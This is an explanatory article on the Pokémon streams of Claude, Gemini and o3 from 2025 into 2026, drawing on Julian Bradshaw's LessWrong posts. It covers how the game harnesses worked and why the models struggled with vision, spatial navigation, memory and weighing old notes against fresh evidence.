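# Julian Bradshaw on why language models struggled to see, navigate and remember in Pokémon

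## Early 2025: the first Claude runs and Bradshaw's first diagnosis

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game that Nintendo released for the Game Boy in the 1990s. The player walks a young trainer around a world laid out on a grid of square tiles, catching creatures called Pokémon and making them stronger through battles. Eight "gym leaders" each award a badge when beaten, and a player with all eight badges then faces the Elite Four, the last and hardest opponents. Routes between towns often pass through mazes, such as the Mt. Moon cave between the first and second badges. Other routes stay blocked until the player finds a particular item, talks to a particular character or teaches a Pokémon a particular move, such as CUT, which cuts down certain small trees. Losing a battle doesn't erase progress in the story. If every Pokémon on the team faints, the player "blacks out" and wakes at the most recent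 Pokémon Center, a free hospital for Pokémon.

In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, used Pokémon to demonstrate its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A chart in Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) plotted each model's progress against the number of actions it had taken. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, while 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee who had been testing successive models on the game since June 2024, streamed the new one playing on Twitch, a live-video site, under the name ClaudePlaysPokemon. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he said he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. He could have programmed a route for it, but that would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did. No one had trained the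 model to play the game, though its training data included a good deal about it.

Julian Bradshaw started writing about the stream in March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI. He wrote the first post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), himself, but it quotes at length an anonymous friend who watched far more of the stream. Bradshaw also wrote an April 2025 comparison of Claude with Google's Gemini. The friend then took over most of the analysis, writing *Research Notes* (2025), the body of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), and most of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), which reports that Claude completed the game in May 2026. Bradshaw edited all three of these posts.

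### From screenshot to button press

A language model takes in text and images and outputs only text, so it needs a harness, the software that links it to the game, to press the buttons. Liu described the early stream's harness in detail in *Claude Plays Pokemon*. One pass through the harness's loop is called an "action" (or a "reasoning step" in later posts).

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the tools Claude may use, Claude's own notes and the recent history of play. The history ends with the newest screenshot, overlaid with markings that show which tiles the character can walk on, and a block of facts that the harness reads from the running game's memory (RAM). Liu reproduces some of these readouts, including one that gives the player's coordinates as (5, 8) on a basement floor of Mt. Moon and another that lists a Wartortle with 28 of its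 59 health points. Hershey supplied the RAM data because Claude so often misread the picture.

Claude then reasons in writing, usually for a paragraph but sometimes for several. In a typical example from Engadget, it writes that it has met a wild Zubat on its way to square (24, 24) and should flee to save its resources. It finishes by calling a tool. One presses buttons, another walks the character to a chosen tile on the screen, and a third edits the notes. When Claude asks for a button press, the harness sends it to an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, then takes a new screenshot, reads the RAM again and adds both to the history for Claude's next action. Claude doesn't see the character walk or hear the thud when it hits a tree, so it has to work out from the new screenshot whether its last move did anything.

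The history grows with every action, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's context window, the most text it could take into account at one time, was 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). The harness cut off the history before the window was full. Liu describes a cut-off after a fixed number of turns, and Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-made digest of an interview with Hershey, puts it at 30 messages. At the stream's pace of about 250 actions an hour, that would be less than ten minutes of play.

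At the cut-off, Claude writes a context summary of its recent progress, battles, discoveries and current aims. The harness then deletes the whole history, including the old screenshots and the record of each failed attempt, and starts a new one with the summary. In an Ars Technica report excerpted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, Hershey says Claude struggles to keep track of what it has already tried.

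Claude kept its notes through each summary. In the first version they were a single document with headings for status, progress, objectives and inventory. Later Hershey let Claude keep as many files as it liked, so when it found a Pokémon Center it could record the coordinates in that town's file. After each summary, a second model instance acting as a critic checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries and sent Claude its comments.

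A screenshot that contradicts a note therefore lasts only until the next summary, while the note lasts until Claude changes it. Claude did fix some errors quickly. Liu shows a status note in which Claude places itself at the door of Cerulean City's Pokémon Center when it is standing in front of an ordinary house. It realized its mistake a few actions later, after the door failed to open. Trying the door was a quick, unambiguous test, but there is no such test for a note that a road exists somewhere to the south, because after any failed search Claude may just not have looked hard enough.

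The notes had gaps as well as errors. The friend observes in *Research Notes* that a model with no memory of the previous hours can't tell which puzzle took a long time, so it doesn't reliably write down the solution. Correct notes didn't always help either. MrCheeze, a commenter on Bradshaw's post, saw Claude record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall and then try the wall again whenever it came into view. MrCheeze also noticed that Claude tended to revisit places its notes mentioned often, which is nearly the opposite of exploring. At the end of 2025, the friend recalled in *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* that 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but only rarely seemed to read them.

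### The March 2025 post

Anthropic had presented three badges as an achievement, and they were one compared with the result of 3.0 Sonnet, which got stuck at home at the start of the game. Bradshaw accepted Anthropic's chart but pointed out that its horizontal axis showed the three badges had taken about 35,000 actions, each with its own written analysis. He had watched the current run reach roughly 12,000 actions in 48 hours, from which he estimated a rate of 10,000 actions per 40 hours and a total of perhaps 140 hours for the benchmark run. By the figure he used, the average person finishes the entire game in 26 hours. He concluded that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would.

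The 26 hours came from a website where players log their own completion times, and commenters objected that people who gave up, or who were embarrassed by how long they took, don't appear there. Bradshaw still thought the comparison tolerable, because Claude never gives up and knows as much about Pokémon as a keen player. The average human probably does take longer than 26 hours, but would have to take more than five times as long to match Claude's time, and Claude still had five badges to win at that point.

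Most of the time Claude lost was in Mt. Moon. The sources number the runs differently, so the two crossing times are easy to mix up. Bradshaw counts three runs on the stream, the first little more than a test. Claude needed 78 hours to get out of the cave on his Run 2 and about 69 on Run 3, which was still in the cave when he published. Some viewers left out the test and called these the first and second runs. Mills does the same in *The Blackout Strategy*, which reports matching times of a little over three days for the first crossing and a little under three for the second.

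Run 2 got through the cave, won two badges and then stalled. Claude never worked out that it had to speak to a character named Bill to go further. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. Hershey abandoned the run at 35,000 actions, the same number as in Anthropic's benchmark but with one badge fewer. Bradshaw writes that this run reached Vermilion City. According to MrCheeze, it ended one town earlier, in Cerulean City, with Claude's notes almost entirely false and Claude obsessed with the city's southern wall. MrCheeze's account fits the game better, since Bill lives just outside Cerulean and the road south opens only after the player has met him.

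In Run 3, which began with the new file system, Claude made the error that Bradshaw and his friend found most telling. About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, it lost a battle and blacked out. The game returns a player who blacks out to the last Pokémon Center they used, which for Claude was on the near side of the mountain. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side, so it deleted its notes on the route through the cave and, according to Mills, added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of goals achieved.

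The only way to Cerulean City was through the cave, but from then on, whenever Claude wandered back in, its notes led it to conclude that it had gone backwards. The quickest way out was to let the whole team faint. Claude wrote this up as a plan, in a file whose name included the words "blackout strategy", and had carried it out at least eight times in a row by the time Mills described it. After each blackout, Claude woke at the Pokémon Center, which its notes wrongly placed beyond the mountain, and celebrated. Then it bumped along the rock outside, looking for a nonexistent road to Cerulean.

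The name Route 4 made the belief harder to correct. Claude was correct that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but, as MrCheeze pointed out, the game uses that name for the stretches both before and after Mt. Moon, so Claude couldn't tell from the name which side it was on. The critic model, which was meant to catch such errors, at first reinforced this one by asserting that Claude had beaten the cave. Much later it identified the loop, and Claude got through the cave.

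By Mills's account, the deliberate fainting solved a problem that existed only in the notes, and it took Claude away from the exit. The plan was new, but this account makes it hard to accept Engadget's view that it was one of Claude's more novel solutions and showed a willingness to try new strategies.

### Why "executive function"

Bradshaw said that Claude had a poor memory, but he and the friend put more weight on what they called executive function, which the friend described as goals, prioritization, attention and the like. Their main example was Run 3. Hershey had rebuilt the memory system between runs, and the friend thought the new files had improved Claude's navigation. But the files could not stop Claude from seeing something, announcing that it had reached its goal and throwing away the relevant files. Waking up in the wrong place and misjudging where it was might be a failure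 of sight or memory, but discarding 25 hours of route notes without first checking was a different kind of failure.

The friend also gave less dramatic but more frequent examples. Claude could either train its Pokémon or push forward, depending on its current goal, but it couldn't do both in one trip as a human player does without thinking. It would fight half-heartedly while the team was healthy and give up on training as soon as the team took moderate damage. It didn't decide halfway through a cave that it was too weak to finish and should use the trip to gain levels. Claude did fairly well in battles, where everything that matters is on the screen at once. The friend guessed that a human who checked in about once an hour to give brief advice would have got Claude ten times further. If that is near the truth, Claude needed a little steering at the right moments.

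With only one run of each system, it is difficult to say how much the new memory helped. The time fell from 78 hours to 69, a small improvement, and Claude spent much of those 69 hours in a loop that the files prolonged. Mills similarly thought that the new files made exploration somewhat more efficient but also gave Claude a place to record the blackout strategy as established practice. Mills expected a stronger model to fix the problem and doubted that a more elaborate harness would.

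The friend had written that a player pressing random buttons can finish Pokémon Red given enough time, that someone had done it, and that such a player would arguably be better than Claude at getting through mazes. Commenters replied that truly random play would take absurdly long, because the game has traps and too many long sequences that must go right. In one trap, the player's Pokémon gets locked into a move that never runs out, against an opponent that always heals in time. One commenter put the odds of escape at about 1 in 68 quindecillion. Bradshaw added a correction to the post, saying that the random runs that had finished involved some human direction or cheating. He kept a weaker claim, that Claude would do better if it took more exploratory actions and fewer carefully reasoned but short-sighted ones.

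Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* had predicted that labs would "unhobble" language models, turning systems that think well for a moment into agents that can complete a project. Bradshaw thought the stream showed that this was still far off. He wrote that forecasts of artificial general intelligence within two years might still come true, but he felt that this would require a new paradigm. A commenter thought the gap was much smaller. Models had recently learned to reason step by step after labs applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to mathematics problems, and the commenter expected one more improvement of that size to give them executive function too.

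### The comparison with children

The most substantial objection concerned the six-year-old. One commenter had played Pokémon Red at eight or nine and had been unable to leave the first room, which requires standing on the carpet and pressing down. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had got stuck in the same room. Others had told similar stories on Reddit. One had mistaken the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. Another had blacked out at Mt. Moon, assumed the game was lost and deleted the save file, and Claude did something similar with its notes. A reporter for The Information, watching Claude go round the same cave, remembered being stuck there at the age of eight. The commenter argued that adults who don't play video games struggle too, because games rely on conventions that only players know. People get past such obstacles by asking someone or searching the web, but Claude could do neither on the stream.

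Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck. They try new things, keep to a strategy more consistently and learn more from their mistakes, so even a six-year-old who had played for as long as Claude would be much further on. He remembered finishing the game himself as a child in about 26 hours. Another reader, who had played Pokémon games before knowing any English, agreed, saying that a child who fails the same way about five times begins to suspect that something is wrong. The reader added that walking around soon becomes automatic for a child, so the one spot that blocks progress stands out, whereas Claude puts as much thought into its thousandth step as its first.

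The objector partly conceded, saying that "worse than a nine-year-old" would have drawn no complaint, but argued that memory, vision and executive function should be judged separately and that the post had sometimes bundled them together. Claude's executive function might not be so bad, the objector thought, and was perhaps even as good as a person's, but its memory, especially its visual memory, seemed worse than a six-year-old's. On this view, bad planning isn't needed to explain the loops in Mt. Moon, because a player that can't recognise a corridor it walked down an hour ago will walk down it again even if it sets sensible goals.

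The March 2025 stream could not settle this, because all three weaknesses were present in every hour of play. One reader suggested having a six-year-old play the same game under the same conditions, but nobody had tried it. The Run 3 deletion still counts in Bradshaw's favour, since Claude had the route notes and chose to delete them. But it deleted them because it did not recognise the Pokémon Center where it woke up, and a child with an ordinary memory for places would have recognised it on sight.

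## April to June 2025: separating the model's failures from the harness's help

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is the same game as Red except for a few of its Pokémon. Within weeks Gemini had got further than Claude. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, publicised the result and noted that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness".

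Bradshaw took up that caveat on 19 April in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* He estimated from the two companies' charts that Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game after about 68,000 actions as Claude was after about 215,000. Claude had made little progress since about action 118,000, almost three weeks earlier. But he concluded that the runs couldn't show which model was better at Pokémon, because the harnesses gave them different information and tools.

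### What Gemini's harness supplied

Gemini's harness had nominally the same parts as Claude's, including a critic model, but it labelled screenshots in more detail and also gave Gemini a minimap in text form. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the minimap recorded the coordinates, type (water, grass, a tree that CUT can remove) and number of visits for each tile Gemini explored, and marked the points that lead to other maps. The tile types came from RAM, so Gemini didn't have to recognise them by sight. Claude had no such record beyond its own notes.

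On the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang defends the minimap by arguing that people build a mental map as they play, which language models can't yet do. Bradshaw thought the labels and the minimap gave Gemini a significant advantage, since neither model was good at reading the game's screen.

He was less sure about pathfinding, where he thought Claude arguably had the better tool, since its harness would walk the player character to any valid tile Claude named. Gemini plotted most routes itself, but from 14 April it could call a second instance of Gemini used only for finding paths. That instance ran a breadth-first search in its written reasoning, checking the tiles one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reached the destination.

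A commenter argued that Gemini in fact had a much better navigation tool. Claude's tool could reach only tiles on the screen, so Claude still had to know roughly which way to go and think of going around a wall instead of through it. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across the map, provided it kept to explored tiles, and could probably get Gemini through a maze in a turn or two when the same maze would take Claude all day. The commenter added that a model that spends all day in a maze has forgotten its plan by the time it gets out. Google reported that the pathfinder produced routes of up to 50 actions and, in extreme cases, 150, which supports the commenter's argument.

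Zhang also kept building his harness during the run. In the Team Rocket Hideout, Gemini couldn't get through a maze of tiles that spin the player off in a fixed direction. Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. He soon added the pathfinder, which solved the maze. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

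One reader called Bradshaw's post a straw man because nobody had claimed to be running a rigorous test. The reader also thought that getting so far with a fairly light harness was a real achievement. Kilpatrick had indeed mentioned the harness, but it is hard to call it light, since Google reports that Zhang removed the screenshots from Gemini's prompt for one stretch of the game and Gemini played about as well without them.

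Bradshaw suspected that vision was the main obstacle for both models, and thought they would do much better if they fully understood the images. Gemini's success without pictures fits that view, but the text that replaced the pictures also gave Gemini a record of where it had been and a map to plan with. Its progress therefore doesn't show how much of Claude's trouble came from vision alone.

Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous benchmark would need at least ten full playthroughs, because luck affected the results so much. Gemini had just failed the Safari Zone, which limits a player's steps, because its bag was full when it needed to accept an item. Claude's times in Mt. Moon varied widely depending on which way it happened to wander. Ten playthroughs might take a year, and by then the labs would have new models.

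### Three models on one harness

Bradshaw's friend had meanwhile run a cheaper test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on substantively the same harness. The harness grew out of a basic one that Hershey had made public, and only the way it presented information differed between models. Gemini consistently noticed the screenshot only when all the text was joined together and placed before it. o3 tended to overlook information returned by a tool, so the friend sent that information as a user message. The runs cost about $30 for 2,000 actions, typically enough to choose a first Pokémon and reach the next town, so the observations in *Research Notes* come mostly from the early hours of the game.

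Those hours were enough to show how badly the models saw. The game opens in the hero's bedroom, with the stairs in the back right corner. All three models usually headed straight for the bed or a plant, identified it as the stairs, and then wandered for another 50 to 70 actions before stumbling on the real ones. Only o3 ever saw the stairs and went directly to them, and it did so once in several tries. By then the friend had added an overlay that coloured blocked tiles red, open tiles cyan and people maroon. The models still tried to walk through red tiles, and they mistook open ground for buildings and walked back and forth looking for the door. When the friend asked Claude to draw a text map of its surroundings while it stood in tall grass in Viridian Forest, an early maze, it drew almost nothing but solid forest.

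The friend thought that bad vision had also stopped Claude's public run. To progress, Claude had to use CUT on one particular tree, which it couldn't tell from the ordinary ones around it. The friend guessed that Gemini might have got further only because it could see the tree. A commenter pointed out that Gemini didn't need to see it, because Zhang's harness read such trees from RAM and labelled them. The commenter did think Gemini had better vision, since it sometimes picked out the right tree in a screenshot and Claude never did. But they also thought Gemini was ahead because it had memorised the whole walkthrough, while Claude didn't know what to do after the third badge.

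Another commenter, who was testing mostly the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on a 2004 remake of the game, found that a model often began to see a feature once someone mentioned it. For example, it could be enough to tell the model that the exit had a red mat, without saying where the mat was. If that holds generally, the models missed some features because they weren't looking for them.

Poor sight doesn't explain the models' trouble with space, either. The friend let them keep text-character maps of each area, but the maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions, and the friend thought they probably did more harm than good. Replacing the screenshot with an exact map of blocked and open tiles from game RAM didn't help, because the models still couldn't turn it into a usable navigation map. Even with coordinates clearly marked and explained, all three were hopeless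 at any route more complicated than a straight line.

Google gives a more favourable account of navigation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve long mazes when it had a text map and a prompt that dealt only with finding a path. In ordinary play it got stuck where the goal looked close but the route began by leading away from it, as in the Rocket Hideout maze. With the map and the pathfinding prompt, it solved that maze at the first attempt. So Gemini could work out a long detour if the harness made it plan the whole route at once, but tended to miss the same detour when it chose its moves a few at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't find such long paths and often failed at simpler ones, which means that success also depended on the model.

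The friend was less worried about memory than expected, because a running history, regular summaries and some saved text solved most of the problem. The models still had no sense of how long a task had taken. A commenter who had watched the Claude stream added that while Claude was stuck, it reinforced its wrong ideas by writing them down one after another, but once it found an idea that worked, it might write only a single line about it.

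The friend was more troubled by how the models weighed evidence. In Professor Oak's laboratory, where the player chooses a first Pokémon from three balls on a table, o3 got the balls' coordinates wrong by two tiles and kept using the wrong coordinates for hundreds of actions. It talked to Oak and to the player's rival, and picked up a Charmander by mistake, even though every screenshot showed the balls' real positions. The friend thought o3's superior recall made this worse, because the mistake never dropped out of its reasoning. Claude was noticeably better at rejecting its earlier claims as nonsense, which the friend thought might be its strongest advantage. Google saw something similar in Gemini, which tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls the observation anecdotal, but it suggests that a longer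 context window won't by itself stop a model from repeating itself.

All three models also rejected the town name that the harness gave them, reasoning that it must be wrong until the prompt included a stern warning that it came from RAM. Although they knew that Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, they often mistook his bespectacled aide in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions acting on that mistake. The friend concluded that the models couldn't give their knowledge of Pokémon more weight than stray text in their context.

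On this evidence, the friend wouldn't rank Claude above Gemini, but wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better on the same harness. The most impressive play came from o3, which once reached its first Pokémon about as fast as the game allows. The friend also thought o3 was the most likely to get stuck in a loop forever.

### What each aid fixed

The friend tried to counter most of these failures by adding to the harness. One new tool let a model attach permanent labels to map coordinates, for example to record where a door led. The harness then repeated the labels in the text and on the screenshot. A model with labels no longer forgot a Pokémon Center it had already found. But the models used the tool only after aggressive coaching in the prompt, and an occasional wrong label, such as an entrance marked on bare ground, could distract them, sometimes for hundreds of actions.

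The harness marked visited tiles as a substitute for a memory of places. Green boxes showed where the model had been recently, and if it went too long without progress, blue boxes appeared on every tile it had ever stood on. The boxes had little effect until the friend told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", a programmer's term for following one path to its end before backing up to the last untried turning. In Viridian Forest, Claude then made a credible attempt at a systematic search but lost confidence just short of the exit. The instruction contained no new information about the forest, so at least part of Claude's trouble there had been its search method.

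The friend's version of the critic model had a prompt describing common ways of getting stuck. The critic broke some loops, but it sometimes repeated a hallucination from the player's history as advice. The friend thought it helped more than it hurt.

On 27 April Bradshaw released a cleaned-up version of the friend's harness in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* ("scaffold" is another word for harness). The harness labelled tiles with words such as "Impassable" and "Explored" instead of colours, because the models seemed to do better when information appeared right where they needed it than when they had to look it up in a legend. Writing "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile also helped, though Bradshaw couldn't say why. Ordinary code now drew the map, which the models had failed to do, and gave the number of moves to each tile. The friend later replaced the drawing with a list of coordinates,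 which worked better. Another tool handed control to a separate model that explored without being given the player's goal.

The new critic first summarised the state of the game, under instructions to always trust game RAM, mostly trust its own knowledge of Pokémon from training, mostly distrust its own vision, and not trust map labels that the model had made itself. It then removed contradictions from the summary before advising the player.

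The friend's tests support putting RAM first and vision last, but knowledge from training can also mislead a model. On Zhang's stream, Gemini spent many hours trying to find a drink called TEA for a thirsty guard who blocks the way. The guard wants TEA in the 2004 remakes, but the item doesn't exist in Red and Blue, where the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. For his next run, Zhang, unlike the friend, told Gemini to disregard what it knew and play as a complete newcomer. Google reports that this prevented several such errors but may have deprived Gemini of useful knowledge at a few critical points.

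| Failure | Aid | What the aid left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading what can be walked on | Colours, later words, on each tile | With colours, models still walked into blocked tiles and saw buildings on open ground |
| Forgetting doors and buildings | Permanent map labels | Models needed coaching to write them, and wrong ones misled them |
| Searching the same ground again | Marks on visited tiles; the words "depth-first search" | Models often ignored the marks; Claude gave up near the exit |
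| Failing to plan a route | Map made by code; automatic walking | The walking tool reached only known coordinates |
| Repeating a failed plan | Critic model | It sometimes adopted the player's hallucination |
| Believing old text over new evidence | Ranking of sources | Knowledge from training could itself be wrong |

Bradshaw's verdict on the whole set was that it helped somewhat but didn't make language models amazing at Pokémon.

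### Two models finish the game

Gemini completed Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after about 106,500 actions. Bradshaw credited much of this to the harness, which labelled individual tiles in great detail, including exits and puzzle pieces. It also used separate instances of Gemini for narrow jobs, such as navigating or criticising the current plan. Zhang had even refined the prompts to the point of reminding Gemini to use SURF, a move for crossing water, when a long route had water in the middle. Because Zhang had added these aids during the run, Bradshaw didn't consider it an entirely clean win, though he still called it a notable accomplishment.

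One of the last additions shows how much such help mattered. Near the end of the game, the player must push boulders onto switches. Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles by itself and was making slow progress on the others. Zhang then added an instance of Gemini prompted with the rules of boulder-pushing. With that prompt, Gemini could solve some complex boulder puzzles on the first attempt.

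Zhang restarted the game on 22 May with a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the finished harness, and didn't intervene. This time Gemini needed 36,801 actions and 406 hours, half the time of the first run. The model, the harness and the prompt had all changed, so we can't tell from the two runs how much each contributed. But Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.5 Flash on one unchanged harness and found that the choice of model had a strong effect.

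Even on the finished harness, Gemini made what Bradshaw called boneheaded decisions. It needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion who follows them. After some defeats, it spent hours solving the cave that leads to them again, when it could have flown straight back. It also tried to restore its Pokémon's health with an item called Full Heal, though if asked, it would correctly explain that the item only cures conditions such as poison.

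OpenAI's o3 then finished Pokémon Red in about 18,000 actions, using its own advanced harness. That is half of Gemini's count, but the two harnesses counted actions differently, and o3 took almost as long as Gemini, about 388 hours.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May, did no better than 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had praised its memory, citing a "Navigation Guide" it wrote while playing Pokémon, but Hershey told a reporter that the model had won just three badges. Its public run still lacked a fourth after about 54,000 actions. Hershey did notice a change related to the missing sense of time, which was that Opus 4 was well aware when it had spent 100 steps on a problem and expressed frustration about it.

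Bradshaw thought that the latest models were only somewhat better at Pokémon than their predecessors and that the harness accounted for most of Gemini's lead over Claude. He thought Opus 4 could very likely beat the game with an advanced harness. A reader wanted to see o3 or Gemini play with a harness as basic as Claude's.

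## Late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 sees more but misses what it is not looking for

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 after 3.7 Sonnet, but none of them got further through Pokémon Red than it had. They only reached the same sticking point sooner. Meanwhile, Google's and OpenAI's models finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game. Claude Opus 4.5 got past the Team Rocket Hideout and the gym of the fourth leader, Erika, which had held up its predecessors for months. On 9 December 2025, Bradshaw published his friend's notes on the run as *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*. By then, Claude had taken 48,854 actions in a little over 300 hours.

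In his introduction, Bradshaw calls the Claude stream a purer test of a model's ability than rival streams, because its harness had stayed simple and Hershey mostly left it alone. Joel Zhang had added a maze solver and a boulder solver while Gemini was stuck, so Gemini's progress was partly due to Zhang's work. Hershey had done nothing substantial to help earlier Claudes past their obstacles, so when a new Claude got through, most of the credit could go to the model.

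Bradshaw acknowledges in a footnote that the harness changed a little. Hershey removed a number of tailored prompts, which if anything made the game harder, and added support for SURF because Claude could now get far enough to need it. Two other changes made the Hideout easier, though Bradshaw didn't think they trivialised it. The harness now labelled the floor tiles that spin the player away as obstructions, and it waited for the spinning to stop before taking the next screenshot. According to Hershey's list of changes, quoted by the LessWrong commenter Levine, the label was added because the automatic walking tool could send Claude across a spin tile by accident, and Claude had no way of realising what had happened. Nobody reported rerunning an older Claude with these changes, so it is hard to say how much they helped in the Hideout. The spin-tile changes can't explain the improvement in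 Mt. Moon, which has no spin tiles.

### Better sight and better notes

The friend had described the models of early 2025 as close to blind. They had struggled to find the three balls on the table in Professor Oak's laboratory. Opus 4.5 found them easily, as did the latest Gemini and GPT models by then. Opus 4.5 also had no trouble finding doors, and it recognised gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came into view. It no longer mixed up Oak with other characters, and it could pick out Erika from the people in her gym.

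Claude also got more use out of its notes. According to the friend, 3.7 Sonnet had rarely seemed to recall anything more than a few messages old, even when it was still in the context window. Opus 4.5 could refer to recent events and avoid an obstacle it had already run into. It gave a passable impression of remembering the last 15 minutes or so. For anything older it depended on its notes, but if it had written down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. The friend thought it hard to overstate how much smoother and faster this made the game.

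Some of this may be due to the harness. According to a comment under *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, Hershey replaced the free-form files with a single notes file when Opus 4 took over the stream in May, and apparently considered it much better. But Opus 4 had the single file too and got no further than 3.7 Sonnet.

Opus 4.5 also corrected its mistakes faster. The friend found this hard to quantify, but attributed it largely to Claude noticing sooner when events were repeating within its context window, and then trying something else. It got through Viridian Forest with little trouble and needed only a few loops around Vermilion City to find the dock. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 actions, while 3.7 Sonnet's two crossings would have taken roughly 17,000 and 20,000 at the rate Bradshaw had estimated in March.

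Claude's sense of space improved less, and the friend still rated it worse than most children's. Claude also hadn't worked out that walking in front of another trainer starts a battle, and treated these fights as more or less random.

One commenter doubted that recognising Oak or Erika showed better vision. A person who had never played Pokémon wouldn't recognise either of them, so perhaps Anthropic had trained the newer model on more Pokémon images. Another participant replied that every Claude since 3.7 Sonnet had learned the game thoroughly from text, including who the fourth gym leader was, but still couldn't make out things it had definitely learned about. Opus 4.5 might have seen more Pokémon images in its general training, but the participant doubted that Anthropic was training for the game, because it had kept Claude's harness limited even after Google and OpenAI had beaten it on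 its own benchmark.

The reply is more convincing about motive than about images. A model can know that Erika is the fourth leader without having seen a picture of her with her name beside it, and more such pictures could well have helped Claude recognize her. They would not have helped it notice a loop or follow its own directions. Bradshaw later wrote that a much newer model's run through another Pokémon game gave the first real reason to suspect that earlier runs had entered the training data, though there wasn't enough information to be confident. That suspicion doesn't apply to Opus 4.5.

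### Blind spots near the goal

Viewers wondered whether Claude would now finish the game easily, until it got stuck at Erika's gym, where a tree blocks the entrance and has to be removed with CUT. Claude spent about four days and 8,000 actions walking in a circle around the top of the building. It tried to walk through walls, and since it knew that CUT had something to do with getting in, it tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, which players can do before the gym.

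When Claude came back more than 13,000 actions later, it found the right tree almost immediately, so poor eyesight alone can't explain why it had missed the tree earlier. The friend also describes Claude walking past the tree, in full view, while looking for an open path, then spotting it a few minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer looking for a path.

Claude took about 9,000 of those 13,000 actions at a single spot in the Hideout. Two left-pointing arrow tiles beside it were the only way forward, but Claude knew that its goal, an elevator, was somewhere to the right, and even thought it could see the elevator. It came to this spot dozens of times, but by the friend's count it seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. It also kept trying to step onto nearby green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, although it could usually tell the two apart when it was further from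 the goal.

Claude also saw things that weren't there. After hours of searching for the elevator, it began to mistake other things for it, including a plain grey wall at the spot with the arrows, even though it had seen the real elevator earlier. The game does draw the elevator so oddly that one reader called it a "weird rug thing". But the friend noticed that Claude was much more likely to misidentify an object as the thing it was looking for when it badly needed that thing to be there.

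### Did Claude fail to see the arrows?

The friend said Claude wasn't choosing to ignore anything. According to the post, the model's attention mechanisms, which determine which pieces of its input influence each step of its output, screen out whatever they treat as irrelevant, so the parts that make decisions are effectively blind to it. The post compares this to inattentional blindness in people. In the classic experiment, viewers concentrating on a basketball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. The friend thought human attention was better built but could fail in similar ways under extreme conditions.

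This is a claim about what happens inside the network, but the friend inferred it from Claude's moves and written reasoning, which can't show directly whether the arrows failed to register. Claude usually wrote a paragraph about what to do next rather than listing everything on the screen, so it could have registered the arrows, judged them unimportant and left them out.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) shows that the difference between what a model can detect and what it reports can be large. Four models looked at medical scans with an unexpected object overlaid on them. On the same images, all four mentioned the object far less often when the prompt told them to count pairs of ribs carefully than when it told them to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected.

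So a model's failure to mention an object is weak evidence that it can't detect it. But the rib-counters lost nothing by leaving out the object, whereas Claude was stuck and looking for a way out, so it had every reason to mention one it hadn't tried. Mere non-reporting is therefore a less natural explanation for the arrows than for the ribs. It is more plausible that Claude sometimes registered the arrows and dismissed them, and the harness may have contributed to this. Its new label marked spin tiles as obstructions, which gave Claude a standing reason to treat the only way forward as a wall. However, earlier Claudes had got stuck in the Hideout without that label, and it has nothing to do with the tree or the elevator.

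Screening out also doesn't explain the elevator mistake well, because there Claude saw something that wasn't in the picture. A simpler explanation for both kinds of mistake is that Claude was unsure what the small, blocky graphics showed and relied on what it already believed to interpret them. If it had written for hours that the elevator was to the right, it would mistake a grey shape on the right for the elevator and dismiss a pair of arrows on the left as background. The friend's tests in the spring had also found that models trusted old text over a new screenshot. If this explanation is right, Claude needed clearer vision and more readiness to doubt its notes, and its attention mechanism isn't necessarily badly built.

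There is some evidence from other models that goals affect where a model looks. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) gave two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, 4,887 photographs of natural scenes and told them either to search for something or to look around freely. (This is not the Zhang who developed the Gemini stream.) The places the models prioritised matched where people had looked, and more closely when the people had the same task. This held even when the object of the search was absent, and also in readings from the models' internal layers. The result makes the friend's idea more credible in general, but prioritising one part of a picture is not the same as missing the rest, and neither model was Claude.

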